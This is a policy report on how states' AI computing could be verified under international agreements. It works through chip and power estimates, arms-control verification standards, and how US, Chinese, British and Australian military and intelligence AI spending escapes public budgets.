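# Verifying State AI Computing When Military Spending Is Classified

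## What has to be checked, and what secrecy takes away

Verifying state AI computing means finding out how many AI chips a government controls and what it runs on them, accurately enough for other governments to act on the findings. Many proposals for international agreements on AI would limit the very large computations that produce the most capable systems. A limit that applied only to companies would miss armed forces and intelligence agencies, which buy much the same hardware and keep much of the spending secret.

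An AI chip is a processor that does enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Analysts usually compare chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100. Eight H100s typically share a server, and a data center is a building that supplies thousands of such servers with electricity, cooling and fast connections. The chips there are used for both training and inference. Training produces or substantially improves a model by processing huge amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers after each batch. Inference is the use of the finished model to get answers. An operator can switch the same chips between training and inference by loading different software, which complicates any attempt to limit training while permitting inference.

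Ideally, inspectors would examine the model itself, since its capabilities are what worry people. But the techniques for reading a model's inner workings are too weak to prove much to another party, according to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Data and algorithms are also poor targets for inspection, because anyone can copy them. The remaining option is compute, the processing capacity of the chips. Chips take up space and draw power, inspectors can count them, and a supplier can refuse to ship them. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Developers also need a great many of them, since the compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade.

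Compute is still a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two changes over time. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, takes the current gain in algorithmic efficiency to be threefold a year. At that rate, a model would need a third as much compute next year as it does this year, so a fixed limit on compute would permit more capable models every year.

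### From a limit on calculation to a number of chips

Proposed limits usually come as a total number of FLOP, a FLOP being one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10^25 FLOP. Take a training run a hundred times larger, 10^27 FLOP. The number of chips it needs is

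$$\text{chips} = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{seconds}}$$

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilization, it performs about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days. A 10^27 FLOP run of that length would therefore need roughly 325,000 H100s.

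An eight-chip H100 server is rated at 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip, so the run would draw about 420 MW before cooling. That is as much as 350,000 average American households use. Parshall assumes that servers in practice run at about 80% of their rating and adds 60% for cooling, which would bring the total to around 520 MW.

The formula doesn't require a 90-day schedule, however. The number of chips needed is inversely proportional to the time available, so a government willing to wait two years needs about an eighth as many, or 40,000 chips drawing 52 MW before cooling. Parshall estimates only 20,000 for the same two-year case because he assumes 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 runs twice as fast. An outsider who has counted the chips correctly can therefore still be wrong by a factor of two about what they can do. Even 20,000 chips would draw 32 MW with cooling, and Parshall estimates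 that satellites can readily pick out a data center at about 10 MW. A government that takes two years and keeps its chips in one place is therefore harder to find, but satellites could still detect the site.

A secret training run can use fewer chips if it takes longer, but one that takes too long loses to a run that somebody else starts later with better chips and methods. Parshall estimates the longest run worth starting as one divided by the sum of the yearly growth rates of hardware price-performance, algorithmic efficiency and spending. At today's rates that comes to about four and a half months, and reaching 10^27 FLOP in that time would take about 210,000 chips. Under a strict agreement that slowed all three, the limit would rise to about two years, and about 40,000 chips would be enough. A small, slow, secret run therefore makes sense mainly when an agreement is already slowing everyone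 else down.

### Completeness and correctness

Wasil and colleagues name two violations that an agreement would have to catch, unauthorized data centers and unauthorized training runs inside known data centers. The two require different checks, which Parshall describes using terms from arms control. Completeness is whether a state has declared every chip that could train a model, and correctness is whether the declared chips are doing what the declaration says.

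A state can pass either check and fail the other. It might declare 100,000 chips and use them for inference as declared, but train models on 40,000 more in an undeclared building. Or it might declare all 140,000 and secretly train models on some of them, in which case inspectors would at least know which sites to inspect.

Arms control has a good record of checking that declarations are correct, but a much patchier record of checking that they are complete. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) describes how satellites and on-site inspections together gave the United States and Russia high confidence in their counts of each other's deployed missiles and bombers. Under New START, their 2010 treaty, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and the two had exchanged more than 3,000 notifications by the time Ifft wrote. Finding what a state has left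 out of its declaration is among the hardest jobs in verification. Ifft gives three examples of activities that routine visits to declared sites did not uncover. Inspectors found most of Iraq's illegal nuclear activity only after a war had given them access, a dissident group revealed Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and a leak that killed local people exposed the Soviet Union's illegal anthrax production.

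### Existence, size and use

A government can keep secret that a facility exists, how large it is, or what it is used for, and each kind of secrecy defeats a different check.

If nobody outside knows that the facility exists, verification cannot be complete. Inspectors don't know where to go, and even the best monitoring equipment measures only the chips in declared buildings. Outsiders can't cite a current example, because any facility they could name would not be hidden from them.

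The TOP500, a twice-yearly public ranking of supercomputers, illustrates how the size of a country's computing capacity can stay hidden, because it ranks only the machines that owners choose to submit. In late 2025, insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) noted that China was known to have several exascale-class machines, capable of around 10^18 calculations a second, and no longer took part in the list. Outsiders knew the machines existed but had no official measurement of them. In June 2026, a previously unlisted Chinese system, LineShine, entered the list in first place at 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It was still first in November, when China had 18 systems on the list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Those totals reflect owners' willingness to submit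 as well as capacity, so they are not a census of either country's supercomputers.

The chip formula can't be used without a size, and outside estimates can be badly wrong. LineShine draws about 42 MW. An analyst who knew only that and assumed 1.3 kW per chip would have estimated that it had about 32,000 H100s, but it runs entirely on general-purpose processors and has none. Published scores can also mislead. LineShine beats the American machine El Capitan on the ranking's standard test, which uses high-precision arithmetic, but El Capitan is about twice as fast on a mixed-precision test, which is closer to the arithmetic of AI training. Declarations under an agreement would therefore need a unit suited to AI work.

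The third situation, in which the size is known but the use is secret, already exists. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reports that its Venado supercomputer has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper superchips, each combining an ordinary processor with an AI chip of the H100's generation. In 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network and began running OpenAI's o3 model on it. The public knows a few broad topics of the work, such as the ageing of plutonium and guardrails against biological threats, but cannot check correctness because it cannot see the computing jobs.

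Venado's published size is still useful for verification. If each superchip counts as one H100, Venado could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would take it 31 years. Anyone who trusts the chip count can therefore rule out that violation on Venado alone without seeing what it computes. Venado could still contribute to a run spread over many sites, or adapt a model that someone else had trained. This check stops working as facilities grow. For a secret site with 300,000 chips, the compute limit rules out almost nothing of interest, so someone has to examine how the chips are used.

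Governments have reasons to withhold even a chip count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points to what arms controllers call the transparency-security tradeoff, which is most severe when basic facts such as location or capacity would reveal other strategic information. A rival who knows how many chips an intelligence agency runs can roughly estimate how much the agency can read and translate in a day.

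### How much certainty is enough

No inspector will ever certify that a large country contains no hidden chips, so verification would be impossible if it required that. Arms control negotiators faced the same problem with missiles and settled for a lower standard, called effective verification. Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, gave the standard its usual wording in 1988, when he defended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, on New START, reprints his definition, which says that if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit".

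This standard is deliberately lower than certainty. It allows minor violations to go unnoticed for good, and significant ones to go unnoticed only while there is still time to respond. Nitze told the senators that the Soviets might hide some missiles and that no verification regime could rule this out (Belcher, 1988, *INF treaty safeguards unprecedented*). In a speech a few weeks earlier, filed with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), he had explained why he accepted that risk. The Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train crews on them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and without those things the missiles would not amount to a significant force. Only inspections anywhere, at any time and with no right of refusal would offer hope of a guarantee. Washington settled for less partly to protect its own secrets, because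 it did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil.

Officials have disagreed since the 1970s about how strict the definition should be. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, traces it to an earlier standard, "adequate" verification. The Reagan administration thought that standard too lax because it ignored militarily insignificant violations, but Woolf finds that the two were much alike in practice. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that a verification regime should also detect patterns of marginal violations.

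The INF Treaty later showed what the standard tolerates. Hafemeister, in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recounts that the United States learned only in 1990, from an East German announcement, that three Eastern European countries held SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty banned. These programs had 72 missiles, none of which Moscow had declared. Moscow maintained that it had handed them over before the treaty took effect, while Washington called the affair a probable violation. Verification had plainly failed the test of completeness, but the 72 missiles were arguably not militarily significant compared with the 1,846 that the Soviets destroyed, and the treaty survived.

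Applying the standard to AI requires answering a question from the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification: what scale of evasion would be militarily significant? For a 10^27 FLOP limit, the formula gives a first answer of tens of thousands of hidden chips over two years, or hundreds of thousands over three months. There is less time for warning than there was with missiles. Nitze could count on a hidden missile force losing its value without tests and trained crews, but a finished model is a file that a state can copy and run on chips it has declared for inference. Hidden computing does lose value as everyone else's methods improve, but warning has to come before the run ends to deny the state the benefit. Wasil and colleagues likewise call for warning signs that are both early and reliable.

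Nitze's definition also leaves out deterrence, as the Senate report notes, although his earlier speech had covered it. Parshall calculates that a rational government cheats only if its chance of getting caught is below gain / (gain + penalty). If the gain from a secret model equals the penalty for discovery, an even chance of detection is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the penalty, inspectors need to catch nine attempts in ten. Nobody can measure the gain or the penalty, but a government that expects a frontier model to decide a war will rate the gain very high.

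## How military AI computing drops out of public budgets

A government's budget is the obvious place to start looking for its AI chips. A data center with tens of thousands of them costs billions of dollars, and where a legislature votes on spending, the government has to ask it for the money. The United States is a useful test because it publishes far more about its armed forces than China or Russia does. In 2026 the Pentagon openly asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for AI computing. According to leaks, the intelligence agencies secretly sought billions more.

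Nobody outside the government can add up US military spending on AI, partly because AI is not a budget category. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, give the example of the $13.4 billion that the Pentagon requested for autonomous systems in 2026. That sum covers much more than the AI in those systems, yet it leaves out the AI that sorts intelligence or predicts when an engine will need repair. Military bodies with intelligence missions may also classify some or all of their AI spending, and the Pentagon keeps its inventories of AI systems secret. Unclassified spending alone reportedly covered more than 800 projects in 2023.

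### Intelligence budgets with only a total

The United States funds intelligence through two programs. The National Intelligence Program pays for the CIA and for most of the intelligence work that other agencies do for the country's leaders, while the Military Intelligence Program pays for intelligence that supports the armed forces. Each year, the government publishes only the total budget for each program and the amount requested for the next year.

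According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), a 2007 law requires the director to publish the national total within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. The law followed a recommendation of the 9/11 Commission. No law requires publication of the military total, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that defense secretaries have disclosed it for every year since 2007.

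Congress appropriated $73.3 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2025, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025). The request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, is $81.9 billion. ODNI's *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives only that figure. The Military Intelligence Program received $30.9 billion for fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). The Pentagon has requested $50.0 billion for fiscal 2027 (Department of War, *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*).

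The national request is the same as the year before, to the nearest $100 million, but the military request is $19.1 billion, or 62%, above what Congress last provided. The increase could pay for a great deal of AI computing or for satellites, or it could just reflect a transfer of existing programs from another budget. Outsiders can't tell which, because the Pentagon will release no other figures.

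### Annexes, special access programs and borrowed accounts

The yearly defense and intelligence bills come with classified annexes, which list the secret programs behind the budget totals and the amount for each. Members of Congress and cleared staff can read the annexes in secure rooms. The public can read only the bills, which mention that the annexes exist.

Special access programs restrict information further, to named people, so a top-secret clearance alone isn't enough. US law requires the Pentagon to report on these programs to the defense committees every year, but for the most sensitive ones the defense secretary can waive the full report and inform only the committees' leaders. The public budget books combine many secret programs in lines labeled "Classified Programs", with an amount and no description. If the Air Force built an AI data center inside a special access program, one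 of those lines would grow, but the public couldn't tell whether the money had gone to a data center or a secret aircraft.

Agencies can also receive money through another agency's budget. *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft defense bill, describes the bill's nearly $1.1 trillion as funding for the Defense Department and the intelligence community together. The Air Force's budget is the best-known example. The service reported requesting $262.6 billion for fiscal 2025, including $45.1 billion that it would pass on to organizations outside its control. The public can see the size of this pass-through but not who receives it. Counting the full request as the Air Force's own spending would overstate that spending by about a fifth. An intelligence agency's chip order could appear in this budget as Air Force equipment.

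Spending on military AI computing is scattered partly because of ordinary bookkeeping. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that other bills fund military construction and nuclear weapons programs. One bill can therefore fund the building for a military data center while another funds the chips. Venado, the classified supercomputer at Los Alamos, falls outside the defense bill because it belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory.

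### Computing bought as a service

When a military command buys a server, the purchase is an equipment cost. If it instead rents the server from a cloud company, it usually pays from its operations and maintenance account, which also covers fuel, training and repairs. The company owns the chips and records them as an investment in its own accounts.

In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) writes that the military already pays for most of the AI tools in use at its headquarters out of operations money, as it does for other recurring services. His company sells such software and wants Congress to set aside more money for it, but his description of the accounts doesn't depend on that. He reports that the war with Iran drained those accounts in 2026, leaving AI to compete with flight hours and exercises for funding. Because the accounts are very large, spending on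 AI computing can grow or shrink without changing their totals much, which makes the change hard for an outsider to see.

The public sees the big contracts. In 2022 the Pentagon awarded Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. That figure is the limit on orders over the life of the contract, which covers storage and email as well as AI. It doesn't show how many chips the military uses. Toh and Ayoub add that separate infrastructure for sensitive defense and intelligence work is reportedly worth tens of billions more.

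Some computing may need no appropriation. In June 2026, AWS announced up to $1 billion in cloud credits for US intelligence agencies (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). Credits work like vouchers, so an agency that runs a model on them uses real chips, but even an accurate classified budget would show little or no spending for it.

### The secret chip request

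The most specific figures for the intelligence agencies come from a leak. In spring 2026, current and former officials told the New York Times that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips for the spy agencies, as reported in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. (This request is separate from the 2022 cloud contract of the same size.) Part of the money was for data centers that could house Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip, which needs liquid cooling and a lot of power. The agencies had not budgeted for such facilities in earlier years, and the shortage kept the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks.

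If the leak is accurate, the request equals 11% of the national intelligence budget. That budget's published total for 2027, released on April 21, before the leak, is the same as for 2026. The chip money might already have been in that total, offset by cuts elsewhere, or it might have been added on top or put in the military program. A published total can include a secret request of this size without changing in a recognizable way.

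The same officials said the administration was reprogramming $800 million to acquire computing capacity sooner. Reprogramming means taking money that Congress approved for one purpose and spending it on another during the year, so the purchase would not appear in the budget Congress passed. Only larger shifts need the consent of congressional committees. The Pentagon publishes many of its unclassified reprogramming requests, which list the programs that gain and lose money. For the $800 million, the public knows only the amount and the general purpose, not what the agencies gave up.

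### The AI Arsenal

The Pentagon's own plan is much more public. In its budget documents, the Pentagon requests $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" in fiscal 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The money would pay for hardened data centers at several sites, built to the security standard the government requires for its most sensitive intelligence, and for the AI chips to fill them. The Pentagon wants the new centers to replace what it calls "scattered clusters" of processors across the armed forces.

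That is much more than outsiders know about the spy agencies' chips, but the published descriptions still omit the number of chips, their locations and the electrical capacity, which verification needs. DefenseScoop calls the mentions of the program brief, and when its reporter asked about the timeline and overall plan, an official replied with general remarks on the importance of AI infrastructure. The money would not necessarily all go to computing, because the Arsenal's funds would also help set up a National Security Investment Fund for factories, energy and logistics. Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War* puts that fund at $1 billion.

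The same budget has a $4.2 billion line called "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", where "sovereign" means the government would own the hardware instead of renting it. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* found the line in the Pentagon's procurement tables, with no funding in earlier years, no breakdown and no agency in charge.

The $4.2 billion is probably part of the $29.5 billion. Both sums are new, pay for computing that the government would own, and depend on the same unusual kind of funding. The smaller sum is also for procurement alone, whereas the Arsenal includes construction. But neither DefenseScoop nor Defence Blog mentions the other's figure, and no public document reconciles the two, so it is safest not to add them together. The 2027 request comes to $29.5 billion if one contains the other, and $33.7 billion if they are separate.

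Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists a third figure of $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal", and MeriTalk reports the same amount. Presumably it covers the 2027 request and spending in later years, but $16.5 billion of it has no public explanation. The government has published three figures for what may be a single program, and the largest is eleven times the smallest.

### Mandatory money

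The unusual funding is mandatory spending, which Congress authorizes in a separate law and which is then available without a yearly vote. Congress normally pays for weapons with discretionary money, which it votes on every year. For 2027 the administration requested $350 billion in mandatory defense spending on top of $1.1 trillion in discretionary money, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It wanted Congress to pass the $350 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by simple majority.

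The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military* argues that a bill passed with Republican votes alone lets the party increase defense spending without agreeing to Democratic spending priorities in return. According to MeriTalk, acting Pentagon comptroller Jules Hurst said officials put high priorities in the package to gain flexibility in how and when they use the money.

One-time mandatory funding gives the Pentagon more flexibility than yearly appropriations but gives the public less information. With yearly appropriations, the Pentagon has to justify a program to Congress again each year and report what it has done so far. One-time mandatory funding is publicly examined mainly before it passes, and the Pentagon can then spend it over several years. Congress put $150 billion for defense into its 2025 reconciliation law, and almost a year later the Pentagon had committed only half of that money,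 according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Outsiders could therefore infer little from the date of the vote about when the equipment was likely to arrive.

Mandatory funding is not necessarily secret. The AI Arsenal relies on it and is one of the best-documented military AI programs anywhere. The committee objects to mandatory funding mostly because long-term programs need steady support and one-time money runs out.

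### What Congress had funded by late 2026

By late November 2026, nearly two months into the fiscal year, Congress had not passed the AI Arsenal's funding. Senior senators from both parties had doubted since at least June that it would, according to Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’: Senate appropriators dim prospects of another defense reconciliation bill*. On November 23, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final defense total would probably be closer to $1 trillion, according to Beinart (2026), in *Coons*.

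The yearly bill could still provide some of the money. The Senate committee's draft, printed in mid-November, moves nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into ordinary appropriations. But $40.6 billion of that appears to go to multi-year missile contracts, $9.4 billion to the Golden Dome missile shield and $5.7 billion to the F-35 fighter. That leaves about $13 billion for everything else, including drones, which is less than half of what the Arsenal needs.

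Another possible source is the emergency request for $87.6 billion that the White House sent to Congress in June, mainly to cover the costs of the Iran war. Lackey found no dedicated money for AI software in it. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail about what the money would buy.

| Item | Amount | Origin of the figure | Position in late November 2026 |
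|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arsenal, fiscal 2027 | $29.5 billion | Budget documents, via DefenseScoop | Congress has not passed the mandatory bill |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | Budget documents, via Defence Blog | Same; probably part of the AI Arsenal |
| Sovereign AI arsenal, several years | $46 billion | Budget request, via Greenberg Traurig | Same; probably includes the AI Arsenal |
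| Chips for intelligence agencies | $9 billion | Leak, via The Philadelphia Inquirer | Needed approval from Congress; outcome not public |
| Faster purchase of computing capacity | $800 million | Leak, via The Philadelphia Inquirer | Reprogramming under way in spring 2026 |

The public can follow the largest request in the table closely enough to know that it is in trouble, but cannot find out whether Congress approved the $9 billion, because the answer would be in a classified annex. The smallest sum, the $800 million, is the most likely to have been spent on chips already. Anyone who judged US military computing by its published plans would expect far too much from the Pentagon and might miss what the spy agencies already have.

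### Clouds that serve both civilian and secret customers

The intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on AWS, which also rents computing to shops, banks and AI developers. This blurs the line between state and private computing somewhat, but the data centers behind the classified cloud are physically separate from the commercial ones and have stricter security. AWS can't quickly convert an ordinary building for secret work, and officials expected a long wait for Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks even if Congress approved the money at once. In principle, then, somebody could count the chips in the secret buildings separately.

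In 2025, Amazon announced a $50 billion effort to upgrade its cloud services for government, more than the whole AI Arsenal request. Because this is a company's investment, it needs no vote and appears in no federal budget. The government pays its share later, through usage bills spread over many agencies and years. The announced sum doesn't separate spending for agencies that forecast the weather from spending for those that intercept communications.

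Agencies can also move some work from classified networks to their unclassified ones, which use the same commercial data centers as the general public. Former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets, but the chip shortage makes it a real option. For that work, the state's computing capacity depends on how much it can rent at the time. Models move in the other direction. A company trains a model in commercial data centers at its own expense, and an agency then runs a copy on a classified network. The NSA uses Anthropic's Mythos model and needs chips to run it, but it didn't have to pay for the chips that trained it. A state can therefore have a frontier model even if a search of its budget would find no training runs.

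Companies also buy secret cloud computing, and the AWS Secret Cloud that Konkel describes is for their classified work. A contractor that uses it to design a weapon pays AWS itself and recovers the cost in the price of the weapon, where the computing is even harder to find than in an operations account.

### China

China publishes one headline figure for defense each March. For 2024 it was 1.67 trillion yuan, or about $232 billion. The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which adds items that Beijing keeps outside the defense budget, such as the paramilitary People's Armed Police and some military research, put that year's spending at $314 billion, about a third higher. The Pentagon, which has an interest in a large number, estimated $330 billion to $450 billion in its 2024 report on China's military. That range is $120 billion wide, so a Chinese program four times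 the size of the AI Arsenal request could fit within the uncertainty.

China publishes no budget line for military AI computing, so researchers have turned to the purchase notices that its military units post. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) identified 343 AI-related contracts among about 66,000 purchase records from 2020 and estimated that the military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Researchers can learn a lot from these records about who sells to the military and what it wants.

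Public procurement notices can prove that a Chinese military unit bought a certain kind of chip, but they are much less useful for estimating the military's computing capacity. *Silicon Twist* (Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu, 2022) identified 97 AI chips in the 2020 notices, nearly all of American design. The military surely had more, because secret purchases don't appear in public notices and many contracts list a finished system without its components. For the same reasons, the absence of notices doesn't prove that a unit bought no chips.

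The TOP500 ranking used to be another source of information about China's supercomputers, but their owners stopped submitting most of the largest ones. In April 2021 the United States restricted exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organizations, including national centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, because of their work for the military. These restrictions gave owners a reason to hide their capacity, which complicates any agreement that depends on declarations. Even a complete list of the centers' machines would not show how much computing the armed forces get, because the centers also serve universities and industry.

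### Britain and Australia

Close American allies keep similar secrets. Britain funds MI5, MI6 and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ through a Single Intelligence Account and publishes the total. A committee of Parliament examines each agency's spending but replaces many of the figures with asterisks in its public reports. In 2021 the Financial Times revealed that GCHQ had signed an unannounced contract for AWS to host top-secret material.

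Australia was more open about a similar deal. In July 2024 its government announced that it would spend at least 2 billion Australian dollars over ten years on a top-secret cloud, which AWS would build and run for the intelligence agencies and the military. It kept the locations secret. Australia evidently considered the risk of disclosing the company and the price acceptable, although the British government had feared harm from disclosure.

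### The case for secrecy

Officials defend budget secrecy on the grounds that spending reveals capability. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, made this argument in 1999 when he opposed a lawsuit to force publication of the total intelligence budget. He argued that rivals who saw the figure every year could follow the trend and work out where the United States thought itself weak. The jump in the 2027 military intelligence request is the kind of clue he meant, even if outsiders cannot yet interpret it.

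The leak about the chip request shows why a government would keep this spending secret. It revealed that the CIA and the NSA lacked a particular generation of chips, that they couldn't run the newest ChatGPT on their secret networks, and that money wouldn't fix this quickly. A foreign intelligence service could plan around that gap. Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, declined to discuss the shortage and criticized the officials who had leaked "sensitive national security deliberations". His response seems reasonable, because a published budget line for AI chips at the NSA would have exposed the same weakness every year.

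Although the public can't see the annexes, congressional committees can read them and refuse the money. Defenders of the system regard this as the proper check on secret spending. It may be adequate for American voters, but it doesn't help the Chinese government learn how many chips the NSA has, because the members of Congress who know can't disclose the number.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for totals than for details. The US government resisted regular publication of the intelligence total for decades but has now published it for nearly twenty years, and it says that releasing the military figure "does not jeopardize any classified activities". The Pentagon went further with the AI Arsenal, publishing the price of a network of secret data centers before building them. It had to do so because it was asking for $29.5 billion, which needed a majority in a public vote in Congress. The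 spy agencies could make their case in private, and the public learned of their $9 billion only through a leak.

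## What budget disclosure and audits can show

Diplomats were trying to limit military budgets decades before AI chips existed. A limit on spending has one advantage over a limit on weapons, which is that negotiators don't have to agree on what counts as a tank or, today, as an AI chip, because every weapon costs money. But the major powers have never signed a spending limit, because governments couldn't compare or check one another's figures. Both problems apply just as well to computing.

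### Ten percent of an unknown quantity

In September 1973 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council cut their military budgets by 10% within a year and give a tenth of the savings to developing countries. Moscow had made similar offers since 1948. Becker (1977), in *Soviet Proposals for International Reduction of Military Budgets*, counts more than 20 in the first two decades. The General Assembly voted for Gromyko's proposal, but it led to no cuts.

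Soviet diplomats recommended percentage cuts partly because they required so little disclosure. At the 1964 disarmament talks in Geneva, the Soviet delegate said that no state would have to reveal how it organized its forces, and that each government would remain "master in his own house" and decide what to cut. Western governments disliked the idea for much the same reason. The American delegate asked whether the cut would apply to budgets or to actual spending, which in some countries differed widely. The Soviet Union published a single total, and foreigners widely suspected it of putting large military costs elsewhere in its accounts. In 1973 Britain's Donald Maitland described such cuts as "arbitrary and unverifiable deductions from an unknown quantity" and asked who would take them seriously.

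China attacked the proposal as unfair. The two superpowers had much larger budgets and arsenals than the other three members, so China saw no reason for all five to cut by the same proportion. A uniform limit on AI computing would probably draw the same complaint from whichever state had less computing capacity.

The Soviet government sometimes offered intrusive checks on military spending, but only as part of general and complete disarmament. A 1955 proposal would have given an international control body unimpeded access to records of military appropriations, and a 1962 draft treaty would have let inspectors see the records of central financial offices. Becker, an economist at the RAND Corporation, concluded that limits on spending need even more openness than limits on weapons. The United States could count missile silos using national technical means, the satellites and other sensors with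 which a state checks another from outside, but these could not reveal military appropriations.

Becker (1977), in *Prospects for agreement to limit Soviet and American military expenditure*, thought agreements to limit military spending were worth pursuing. He noted that SALT I, the first US-Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, had not reduced spending on strategic forces, and he saw distinct advantages in restraining spending directly. The superpowers came closest to doing this at the end of 1963, when they coordinated small cuts in their military budgets, though both had apparently planned the cuts for other reasons.

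### A form with no row for computing

The experts whom the General Assembly appointed after Gromyko's speech tried to make military budgets comparable by having every government fill in the same table. They drafted it in 1976 and later tested it on 14 countries, according to a history that the United Nations (2010) wrote with SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 1980 the General Assembly recommended that all members complete the table by the end of April each year. In the same resolution, it told the experts to work on the remaining problems of comparing spending between countries and verifying cuts.

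They made some progress on comparison. In 1982 they recommended price indexes for each country's military sector and exchange rates that reflected what each currency could buy. They recognized only that a verification system might be necessary, although the United Nations General Assembly recalled that year that any agreement should include verification satisfactory to all parties.

Meanwhile, a separate UN commission was negotiating principles for budget cuts and had agreed on nearly all of them by 1986. Western countries insisted on comparable, open figures before negotiating any cuts. The Warsaw Pact rejected this precondition, and the dispute delayed the final text until 1989. By then the Cold War was ending and governments had lost interest in negotiating cuts, but they kept the reporting form to build confidence.

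On the United Nations form for reporting military spending, governments enter what they spend on personnel, operations, procurement and construction, and research, divided among the army, navy, air force and other bodies. The form has separate rows for ships, artillery and nuclear warheads, but none for computing. A military data center's chips would probably fall under "electronics and communications" and its building under "electronics facilities", while rented computing would fall under "purchased services". A government can complete the full form and still obscure these details. Australia's entry in the United Nations' *Objective information on military matters, including transparency of military expenditures* (2025) lists all 14.1 billion Australian dollars of its procurement under "other" and another 6.2 billion under "purchased services". Neither number can be used to identify spending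 on the top-secret cloud that Australia announced in 2024.

By July 2025, 62 governments had reported their military spending for that year, including eight that reported none. An average of 23 governments reported each year in the 1980s, and 74 between 2001 and 2009. SIPRI (2026) ranks the United States, China, Russia, Germany and India as the five biggest military spenders, and of these, only Germany was among the 62.

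Secrecy only partly explains why states don't report their military spending to the UN. Of the 90 states that had reported at most once in seven years, 16 published fairly or very detailed military budgets online and 21 published nothing, according to the UN history. The United States publishes far more about its spending than would fit on the UN form. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a government is hiding something. Completed reports are also weak evidence of full disclosure, because the UN publishes them without auditing them. When SIPRI compared the reports with its own data, it found that states most often left out military pensions, followed by the costs of support and command, and paramilitary forces. Reports can also omit military research funded from a general science budget and weapons bought with oil revenue outside the budget.

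Governments also keep changing what counts as military spending. NATO members agreed on new spending targets in 2025, and Jade Guiberteau Ricard of SIPRI warned in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter that these could blur the line between military spending and wider spending on "defence- and security-related" purposes. Spending on a data center shared by an army and a civilian ministry could be classified either way.

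The Vienna Document goes a little further. Its transparency rules cover the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which span Europe, North America and Central Asia but don't include China. Members exchange details of their forces every December and share their defense plans and budgets during the year, according to the OSCE's *Ensuring military transparency*. The budgets use the UN's categories, and members can question one another about the figures. The rules allow visits to check troops and equipment, but nobody inspects the accounts.

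Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends the Vienna Document as a model for voluntary exchanges on military AI. He expects governments to be more willing to discuss budgets, doctrine and hardware than to let anyone inspect their software. This may not extend to chips, because he is writing about AI in tanks and aircraft, which the document's equipment rules already cover. He also thinks members are unlikely to update the document to cover AI soon, because Russia's war in Ukraine has destroyed so much trust.

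### The CIA's building blocks

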